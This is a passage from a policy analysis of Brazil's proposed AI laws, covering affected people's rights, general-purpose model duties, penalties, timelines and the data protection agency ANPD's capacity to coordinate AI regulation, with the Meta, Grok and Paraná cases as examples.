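Everyone affected by AI would have the right to know that they are interacting with it, to have their personal data protected, and not to suffer unlawful discrimination. Article 6 would give people affected by high-risk systems three more rights. An applicant could ask the supermarket to explain the program's recommendation, and could also challenge it and have a human review it.

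The explanation would have to be free and in plain language, but companies could withhold trade secrets. Pacheco's text gave them fifteen days to reply, with one extension of the same length. The Senate replaced this with "a reasonable period" and left the ANPD to set deadlines, which could be longer for complex systems and small companies. The usefulness of the right will depend largely on these deadlines, since a job applicant may need an answer before the job is filled.

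The LGPD, Brazil's data protection law, already regulates some of what the system would supervise. ANPD's *Análise preliminar pela Autoridade Nacional de Proteção de Dados* noted that Pacheco's bill interacted with the LGPD at several points. Article 20 of the LGPD gives people the right to request a review of fully automated decisions. It originally required a natural person to do the review, but the provisional measure that created the ANPD removed that requirement. Congress tried to restore it in 2019, but President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed the provision, arguing that it would make many companies' business models unworkable, especially those of startups. A company can now answer an Article 20 request by having one program review another's decision.

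| | LGPD, Article 20 | Senate bill, Article 6 |
|---|---|---|
| What people can challenge | Decisions made solely by automated processing | Decisions, recommendations and predictions |
| Which systems | Any that use personal data and affect the person's interests | High-risk systems only |
| Human reviewer | Not guaranteed | Guaranteed, subject to context, risk and the state of technology |

The Senate bill would help most where a recruiter formally makes the decision but nearly always follows the program's ranking. The supermarket could argue that such a decision was not solely automated and so fell outside Article 20 of the LGPD, but the bill expressly covers recommendations. The LGPD would still be important for automated decisions that are not high-risk.

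The new right to human review is also limited. Reviews must take account of context, risk and the state of technology, which a chain with 100,000 applicants might use to justify a very brief check. Article 8 separately requires people to supervise high-risk systems and be able to intervene. This duty does not apply if supervision is demonstrably impossible or would take disproportionate effort, but the company must then adopt effective alternatives. In a study, the industry federation of Minas Gerais state nevertheless praised the emphasis on effective human supervision (FIEMG, 2025).

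Two senators proposed amending the bill's guidelines on work to guarantee human review when AI is used to discipline or dismiss workers. Gomes rejected the amendments, preferring to let the executive develop labour policy. Even without them, Article 14 lists systems used for dismissals as high-risk, and the general right to human review would apply.

An applicant could complain to the regulator or go to court, alone or as part of a collective action. In a claim for damages, the judge would shift the burden of proof to the company if the victim was at a disadvantage or if how the system works made the case excessively hard to prove. That shift could matter more than the explanation, since an applicant rarely has the data to show that a program discriminates.

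### General-purpose and generative AI

The hiring program might run on a general-purpose model bought from another company. Developers of general-purpose and generative systems would have to do the preliminary assessment that is voluntary for others, and check for possible "systemic risk". The bill defines this as potential adverse effects with a significant impact on fundamental rights. The EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk above a certain amount of training computation, but the Brazilian bill sets no numerical threshold, so developers would first judge their own models against a vague definition.

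If a system had systemic risk, Article 30 would require its developer to do the following before releasing it commercially:

- describe the model and document tests for foreseeable risks;
- document the risks it could not remove;
- use only lawfully collected and properly managed data;
- publish a summary of the training data;
- design the system to use less energy and fewer resources;
- give other companies clear technical documentation.

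These duties would also apply to free and open-source systems. A developer that offers its model through an API, which lets other software use it, would have to help its customers reduce risks and respect people's rights. The software company could therefore ask the model's developer for the information it needed to assess the hiring program. The ANPD, working with the other regulators, could simplify or waive the duties depending on the risk.

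Several amendments would have limited these obligations to high-risk systems. Gomes rejected them, arguing that the text already confined the heavier duties to systemic risk. But on 5 December he deleted an article that would have required every developer of generative AI to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, the environment and the integrity of information. Below the level of systemic risk, few obligations remain beyond the preliminary assessment and rules on content.

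Article 19, one of those rules, would require AI-generated images, audio, video and text to carry an identifier that lets people check their origin, in a form set by regulation. Artists could put the notice in the credits or metadata if there was no risk of spreading false information. Data Privacy Brasil complained that the bill has no specific tools against AI disinformation, such as compulsory labelling. Article 19 partly addresses this, although an identifier hidden in a file would not warn social network users.

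Developers would also have to disclose the copyrighted works they used, and owners could prohibit that use or demand payment. Libraries, museums and research institutions could mine works for non-commercial research under certain conditions. The bill gives people no equivalent right to keep their personal data out of training. Data Privacy Brasil proposed one, arguing that X, LinkedIn and Meta had started using their users' data by default and that the LGPD's existing right to object had not worked.

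Designating a model as materially relevant under the government bill would not necessarily trigger the duties in Article 30, which depend on systemic risk. If Congress passes both bills, it should either use one term or state how the two are related. Otherwise, a regulator could designate a model and its developer could still deny having any duties under Article 30.

### Serious incidents and penalties

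Suppose after a software update the program starts rejecting nearly all women who apply for warehouse jobs. Once either company learned of this unexpected effect, Article 25 would require it to tell the regulator and the other company immediately. The companies would also have to notify the applicants where necessary.

Article 42 of the bill sets out a separate procedure for serious security incidents, which include threats to life, interruptions to critical infrastructure, major damage to property or the environment, and serious violations of fundamental rights. Mass discrimination could qualify as a violation of rights, though companies might deny that it was a "security" incident. Companies would not have to report incidents until the regulator had set a deadline and criteria for seriousness. The ANPD already requires notice of serious data breaches within three working days, which could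 serve as a model. After receiving a report, the regulator could order companies to reverse or limit the damage.

The ANPD could then investigate and, after hearing the companies' defence, impose one or more penalties. Article 50 provides for:

- a warning;
- a fine;
- publication of the violation;
- exclusion from regulatory sandboxes for up to five years;
- partial or total suspension of the system, temporarily or permanently;
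- a ban on processing particular databases.

Public bodies could receive any of these penalties except a fine. Anyone who develops, supplies or uses a prohibited system would receive at least a fine, and a company would also have its activities partly or wholly suspended. In urgent cases the ANPD could act before the investigation ended, including by imposing a fine to force compliance.

The maximum fine is R$50 million per violation, but a private company's fine can't exceed 2% of its group's gross revenue in Brazil in the previous financial year, excluding taxes. If the supermarket's group had revenue of R$1.5 billion, the limit would be R$30 million per violation. If the ANPD found two violations, such as failing to test for discrimination and refusing human review, the total could reach R$60 million. For a group with revenue of R$4 billion, 2% would be R$80 million, so the R$50 million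 maximum would apply to each violation.

This calculation follows the LGPD, which uses the same two figures and clearly makes R$50 million the ceiling. Gomes's text is less clear because of a misplaced "or" before the 2%. A regulator could argue that the percentage is an alternative, which would raise the maximum to R$50 million for the smaller group and R$80 million for the larger. Congress should remove the ambiguity, since it affects every large company.

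The size of a fine would depend on twelve factors, including the seriousness of the violation, the company's good faith, its profit from the violation, its financial position and whether it corrected the problem quickly. The ANPD would have to publish a method for calculating fines after a public consultation. Until it did, companies could predict little about a fine beyond the maximum.

The companies could also face penalties under the LGPD and consumer law for the same conduct. Two amendments, both titled *Emenda ao PL 2338/2023*, sought to limit this. Senator Mecias de Jesus's amendment would have had sectoral regulators impose the penalties and barred a second penalty for the same conduct. Senator Esperidião Amin's would have prevented AI penalties from being added to those under the LGPD and the consumer code. The Senate adopted neither proposal. Regulators would have to take earlier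 penalties into account but could still impose another.

SIA members would have to pass any information relevant to competition law to CADE, the competition authority. If CADE had concrete evidence of a violation, it could order developers of high-risk systems to give it access to their training and test data.

### When the rules would start

The Senate bill would take effect in stages. The example dates assume publication on 1 March 2027.

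| Start | Provisions | Example date |
|---|---|---|
| On publication | The SIA and its powers, except penalties; disclosure of copyrighted works; incentives for innovation | 1 March 2027 |
| After 180 days | Prohibited uses; duties for general-purpose and generative AI; other copyright rules | 28 August 2027 |
| After 730 days | High-risk duties, rights of affected people, incident reports and penalties | 28 February 2029 |

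The long delay for high-risk systems gives regulators time to write the rules that many of the duties depend on. The delay for penalties is harder to justify, because prohibited uses would become illegal after 180 days but the SIA could not fine anyone for them under this law for the next year and a half. Courts could still award damages, and the ANPD could act if the AI system also broke the LGPD.

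The government bill would take full effect on publication. If both bills became law on the same day, the ANPD could immediately order an impact assessment of the hiring program, but the Senate bill's articles on what an assessment must contain would not take effect until two years later.

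## Whether the data protection agency can coordinate AI regulation

The ANPD proposed itself as Brazil's AI regulator before any Senate draft named it. In July 2023, two months after Pacheco introduced his bill, it published an analysis that recommended a central authority and offered to fill the role. In October it proposed that the executive make policy, the ANPD act as central regulator, sector agencies regulate their own fields, and a council advise. The government's 2025 bill proposes much the same structure.

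The ANPD's main argument is that its data protection work already crosses sectors and overlaps with AI. In its May 2024 comments to the Senate, it therefore asked for powers beyond coordination: to be the only body able to impose penalties under the AI law, to prevail over other public bodies where their powers over AI overlapped, and to have the final administrative say on how to interpret the law. The ANPD already has similar powers under the LGPD. Under its proposal, it would have to consult sector regulators before making rules for their sectors or imposing the heaviest penalties on their companies.

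The ANPD's two reasons were that people's rights should not change from one industry to the next and that a division between "full" and partial powers would be hard to apply in practice. The earlier example of a bank's hiring program shows that the second concern was justified. The Senate nevertheless kept the division and let sectoral authorities impose penalties, so the ANPD became the proposed coordinator without the powers it had thought a coordinator needed.

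### The case for sector regulators and ministries

Dora Kaufman, who researches the social effects of AI, made the most direct case against the ANPD as coordinator at the Chamber's hearing of 16 September 2025. She argued that its expertise is in personal data, which most AI applications do not involve. According to *Informação Técnica*, Carneiro and Fernandes's summary of the hearing for the Chamber, she proposed that sector agencies have the final say in their own fields and that ministries set up departments to regulate activities that have no agency. The SIA's members would elect one of themselves as coordinator for two years, to harmonise rules and share good practice.

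Kaufman's premise is probably true of AI as a whole, much of which is used to forecast demand, inspect products or control machines. But it is a weaker objection to the Senate bill, whose heaviest duties apply to high-risk uses. Of the twelve high-risk uses the bill lists, about ten normally involve information about identifiable people. The main exceptions are safety devices in infrastructure and autonomous vehicles, and much of Brazil's infrastructure already has a regulator. The objection is stronger for general-purpose models, where the ANPD would have a leading role and some risks, such as help with cyberattacks, have little to do with personal data.

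She also argued that no central agency could know enough to regulate every sector that lacks a regulator. But her plan would require several ministries to build AI expertise at once, and she acknowledged that they would need training first. The President can dismiss ministers at will, and many ministries promote the industries they would be regulating. The plan makes most sense for employment, because the Labour Ministry knows more about hiring than the ANPD does. A coordinator that changed every two years would have little time to learn the job.

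Industry prefers sector regulators partly because it already knows them. At the same hearing, Marcos Ferrari of Conexis, which represents telecommunications companies, praised Anatel's efforts to simplify its rules and warned against adding to the sector's regulatory burden. He argued that AI used to manage networks does not affect fundamental rights and should not count as high-risk. But he also asked the deputies to exclude telecommunications from the law altogether, which is an argument for exemption rather than for sector regulation, since Anatel would have no AI law to enforce in its own sector.

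Kaufman thought earlier hearings had produced a consensus that sector agencies should lead. Any such consensus did not extend to giving up central regulation. Renan Gaya of the management ministry told the same hearing as Kaufman that Brazil needed both sector agencies and central regulation because the sectors were so different.

Civil society groups have pressed for a stronger central authority. Data Privacy Brasil wants the ANPD alone to set the procedure for impact assessments, and the Coalizão Direitos na Rede, an alliance of digital rights organisations, has also supported centralisation. The argument is that sector agencies exist mainly to keep markets working and may treat discrimination as secondary. Their daily dealings with the same companies also make them easier to influence. Palma would reply that companies have even more reason to influence a single powerful agency. Both risks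 are real, which is a reason to divide the work, but a divided system needs a coordinator with enough staff and independence to do its job.

### Staff, money and independence

The ANPD has become more independent since the Senate passed the AI bill. A provisional measure of 17 September 2025 made it a regulatory agency, and Congress confirmed the change in February 2026 as Law 15.352. It now comes under the general law on regulatory agencies, which guarantees freedom from hierarchical control and protects directors during their terms. New directors serve five years instead of four. In 2024, the ANPD had asked the Senate to write almost the same guarantees into the AI bill. These guarantees would give the ANPD a legal basis for resisting the CBIA if ministers tried to direct the agency's decisions, although the President still chooses its directors, with the Senate's approval.

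On the same day, a decree also made the ANPD responsible for enforcing Law 15.211/2025, the child online safety law known as the ECA Digital. The law sets rules for digital services on age checks, parental supervision, games and advertising. Enforcing it is a large job, so much of the agency's recent growth is for work other than AI.

Ortunho Junior, then president of the ANPD, gave the Chamber the agency's staff and budget figures up to the end of 2025 in *Importância, planejamento, propostas e ações da Agência Nacional de Proteção de Dados* (2025). The October 2026 staff figure comes from the ANPD's six-year report, which Queiroz examined in *Coronel Ortunho se despede da ANPD* (2026).

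| Year | Staff | Budget (R$ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 50 | – |
| 2022 | 77 | 38.1 |
| 2023 | 121 | 36.8 |
| 2024 | 141 | 23.9 |
| 2025 | 157 | 14.0 |
| 2026 | 412 (October) | 15.6 (proposed) |

The ANPD's staff more than doubled in 2026, but few of them are permanent. In October, 188 were on loan from other public bodies and 171 were on temporary contracts. The 2025 measure created a career service for the agency with 200 specialist posts, but the agency had not yet filled them. It could lose much of its experience when the loans and contracts end.

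The 2026 budget proposal gave the ANPD the least discretionary money of the twelve agencies that Ortunho Junior compared. The next lowest, the water agency ANA, was to receive almost R$30 million, and Anatel was to receive R$205 million. The ANPD estimated that it needed about R$25 million in 2026 without expanding and R$39 million if it expanded. Its *Relatório Anual Circunstanciado 2025* (2026) reports that its budget has since grown but does not give the amount. Money was not the agency's only constraint, since it completed only about a third of its planned purchases in 2025.

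The agency's record on penalties is weak. First-instance decisions took an average of 474 days in 2023 and 609 days in 2024, and the agency concluded no penalty cases in 2025. By October 2026 it had opened 36 such cases in six years and concluded eight. Most of the unfinished cases are probably recent, since Ortunho Junior counted only five pending in December 2025, and 21 of the 36 involve organisations that ignored the agency during a check on data protection officers and complaint channels. The agency can still impose large fines, as it did in August 2026 when it fined TikTok's Brazilian company R$153.7 million over its handling of children's data.

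The greater worry is whether the ANPD can write rules fast enough. The Senate bill would give it about two years to prepare general rules on explanations, impact assessments, incident reports and fines before the high-risk duties began, and it has worked far more slowly than that. Its agenda for 2025 and 2026 had 19 items, of which it had completed or closed two by October 2026. A rule on AI under the LGPD had been on the agenda for 2023 and 2024 and was still unfinished.

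The agency is trying to build its technical knowledge. Lobato (2026), in *ANPD terá centro de IA e reforça estrutura para fiscalizar novas tecnologias*, reported that its innovation laboratory was setting up an AI centre to train staff and provide the infrastructure to analyse AI systems. The agency still buys some expertise. Queiroz (2026), in *ANPD paga R$ 82,8 mil por consultoria*, identified five consultancies, costing about R$83,000 each, for studies on AI, children's safety, advertising and platforms' use of data. Ortunho Junior's term had ended that month, and Iagê Miola was the agency's interim president.

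### The Meta order and later AI cases

The ANPD has been much faster when it orders a company to stop a practice before deciding whether to punish it. The best-known example concerns a new Meta privacy policy that took effect on 26 June 2024 and let the company train generative AI on public posts and photographs from Facebook and Instagram. Meta relied on "legitimate interest", a legal ground that lets a company use personal data without consent if people's rights do not outweigh its reasons.

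On 2 July the ANPD suspended this use of data in Brazil, with a fine of R$50,000 for each day of non-compliance. It used a preventive measure, which does not require a final finding that the company broke the law. The agency gave four preliminary reasons:

- legitimate interest appeared to be the wrong legal ground, particularly because posts can contain sensitive data, to which it does not apply;
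- Meta had not explained the change clearly enough;
- people who wanted to object faced unjustified obstacles;
- the policy lacked adequate safeguards for children's data.

Meta asked the ANPD to reconsider. The agency kept the ban but gave the company more time to show that it had complied. In mid-July Meta switched off some of its generative AI features in Brazil. It then agreed to notify users by email and in its apps, simplify the objection form, and let people without accounts object. It also agreed not to train on data from the accounts of under-18s until the ANPD decided whether it could. On 30 August the agency lifted the ban, and Meta could begin training 30 days after notifying users.

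The ANPD acted within a week of Meta's policy taking effect and got the company to change its plans for the whole country. But Meta could still train on adults' posts unless they objected, so the agency changed the conditions for training more than the training itself. The case also depended entirely on the LGPD, so the ANPD would have had no power to act if Meta had trained a model on data about machines or the weather, however dangerous the model was. The case is good evidence that the agency can stand up to a large company, but little evidence of whether it can judge a model's safety.

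The Grok case went a little further, because an AI system produced the harmful material. X users were using the platform's chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised images of real women and children. The ANPD received a complaint from the federal deputy Erika Hilton on 14 January 2026, and within a week it issued a joint recommendation with federal prosecutors and Senacon, the consumer protection agency. IAPP's *The Grok case in Brazil* reported that X was to create procedures within 30 days to find and remove such images, suspend accounts that produced them, and prepare an impact assessment for Grok. *Brazil issues recommendation for X to tackle fake sexualized content through Grok* (Barbosa and Romani, 2026) reported that the three bodies could take further measures if X did not accept the recommendation.

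On 11 February the three bodies found X's response insufficient and imposed further obligations, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Data Protection Authority, Federal Public Prosecutor's Office, and National Consumer Secretariat* (2026). The ANPD could intervene because a picture of an identifiable person is personal data, even if AI has altered it. The case showed that the ANPD could work under pressure with other bodies, though prosecutors would not belong to the SIA.

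The executive has begun to use the ANPD as an AI regulator without waiting for Congress. Two decrees of May 2026 gave the agency powers that depend less on data protection. One prohibits the use of AI to create or alter intimate images of other people, and the other requires internet companies, including app stores, to act against criminal content. In August the ANPD (2026) planned to investigate apps that make such images. It would ask Google's and Apple's stores for download figures and contact details, then question the makers of apps that together accounted for at least 95% of downloads.

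The agency has also acted against a state government. In August 2026 it suspended facial recognition in Paraná's public schools, where teachers photographed their classes and software recorded who was present. In 2021 the state had put the programme's reach at about a million students. Queiroz (2026) reported in *Paraná pode ser punido pela ANPD em meio à privatização da Celepar* that the ANPD found an inadequate legal basis, weak evidence of security and benefits, and obstruction of its investigation. The state has until 15 December to defend itself in a penalty case. The investigation resembles the work that the SIA would involve, since the agency asked whether the system was necessary and whether its algorithms were reliable. However, the system had been in permanent use since 2023 when the agency suspended it.

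### Sandboxes

In a regulatory sandbox, a company tests a system within limits set by the regulator, such as a maximum number of users, and the regulator can stop the test. The company learns how to comply before a full launch, and the regulator sees how the technology works before writing permanent rules. Under the Senate bill, companies would remain liable for harm to others during a test. Under the government bill, the CBIA's guidelines on relaxing obligations could influence how far regulators relaxed the rules for these tests.

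In its 2024 comments, the ANPD proposed setting common objectives and limits for AI sandboxes, with sector regulators adding their own. This would reduce the risk of companies choosing the most lenient regulator. Alexandre Amorim, president of Serpro, the federal data-processing company, told the September 2025 hearing that sandboxes would help developers adapt to the law. He also suggested a provisional SIA to start applying the law.

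The ANPD already runs a pilot sandbox on AI and data protection with the United Nations Development Programme and the University of São Paulo. In 2025 it selected the start-ups Metatext, Synapse AI and Prevvine to take part. The pilot focuses on algorithmic transparency, meaning how a company can explain what its system does with personal data. This is useful preparation for the Senate bill's right to an explanation.

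The pilot has won international recognition, including an award from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. But the ANPD's annual report for 2025 describes the launch and expected benefits and gives no test results. The three start-ups in the pilot could help the agency write better guidance, but they are a small sample for a system that would cover hospitals, banks and police forces. The pilot will be more useful if the ANPD publishes what failed as well as what worked.

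### Choices in other countries

In the European Union, the European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most other AI systems. Financial supervisors cover many uses by banks, and data protection authorities have a role in sensitive areas such as policing and border control. Amendments adopted in 2026 extended the AI Office's supervision, with some exceptions, to systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and to AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines.

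The ANPD would have to coordinate other regulators, as a lead authority does in an EU country, and also handle the general-purpose models that the EU gives to a specialised office. The EU's arrangement suggests that a data protection authority can sensibly be part of the system, but that advanced models need a dedicated team. At the September hearing, Virgílio Almeida, a computer scientist at the Federal University of Minas Gerais, proposed something similar, a national reference centre to set protocols and limits for AI. Such a centre could advise the ANPD without taking over its powers.

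Spain created a new agency for supervising AI, AESIA, in 2023, although its data protection authority and other regulators also have responsibilities under the EU law. A new agency can hire staff with AI expertise from the start, but it needs time to recruit and gain authority, and it still has to agree with other regulators on who is responsible for what. Brazil would face the same delay if it created one, with the added difficulty that the ANPD has yet to fill its own permanent posts after six years of operation. The Netherlands is closer to the Brazilian proposal, because its data protection authority has had a separate department for coordinating the supervision of algorithms since 2023.

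South Korea gave the main role in AI regulation to its science ministry, which also promotes the industry. The ministry enforces the AI law that took effect in January 2026, though the government planned to hold off on fines for at least the first year. A committee chaired by the president sets national strategy. This arrangement makes it easier to align regulation with industrial policy, but it leaves the ministry less independent of the government's economic goals. Under the Brazilian government's bill, the CBIA would similarly set political direction, but the ANPD and the sector regulators would handle enforcement.
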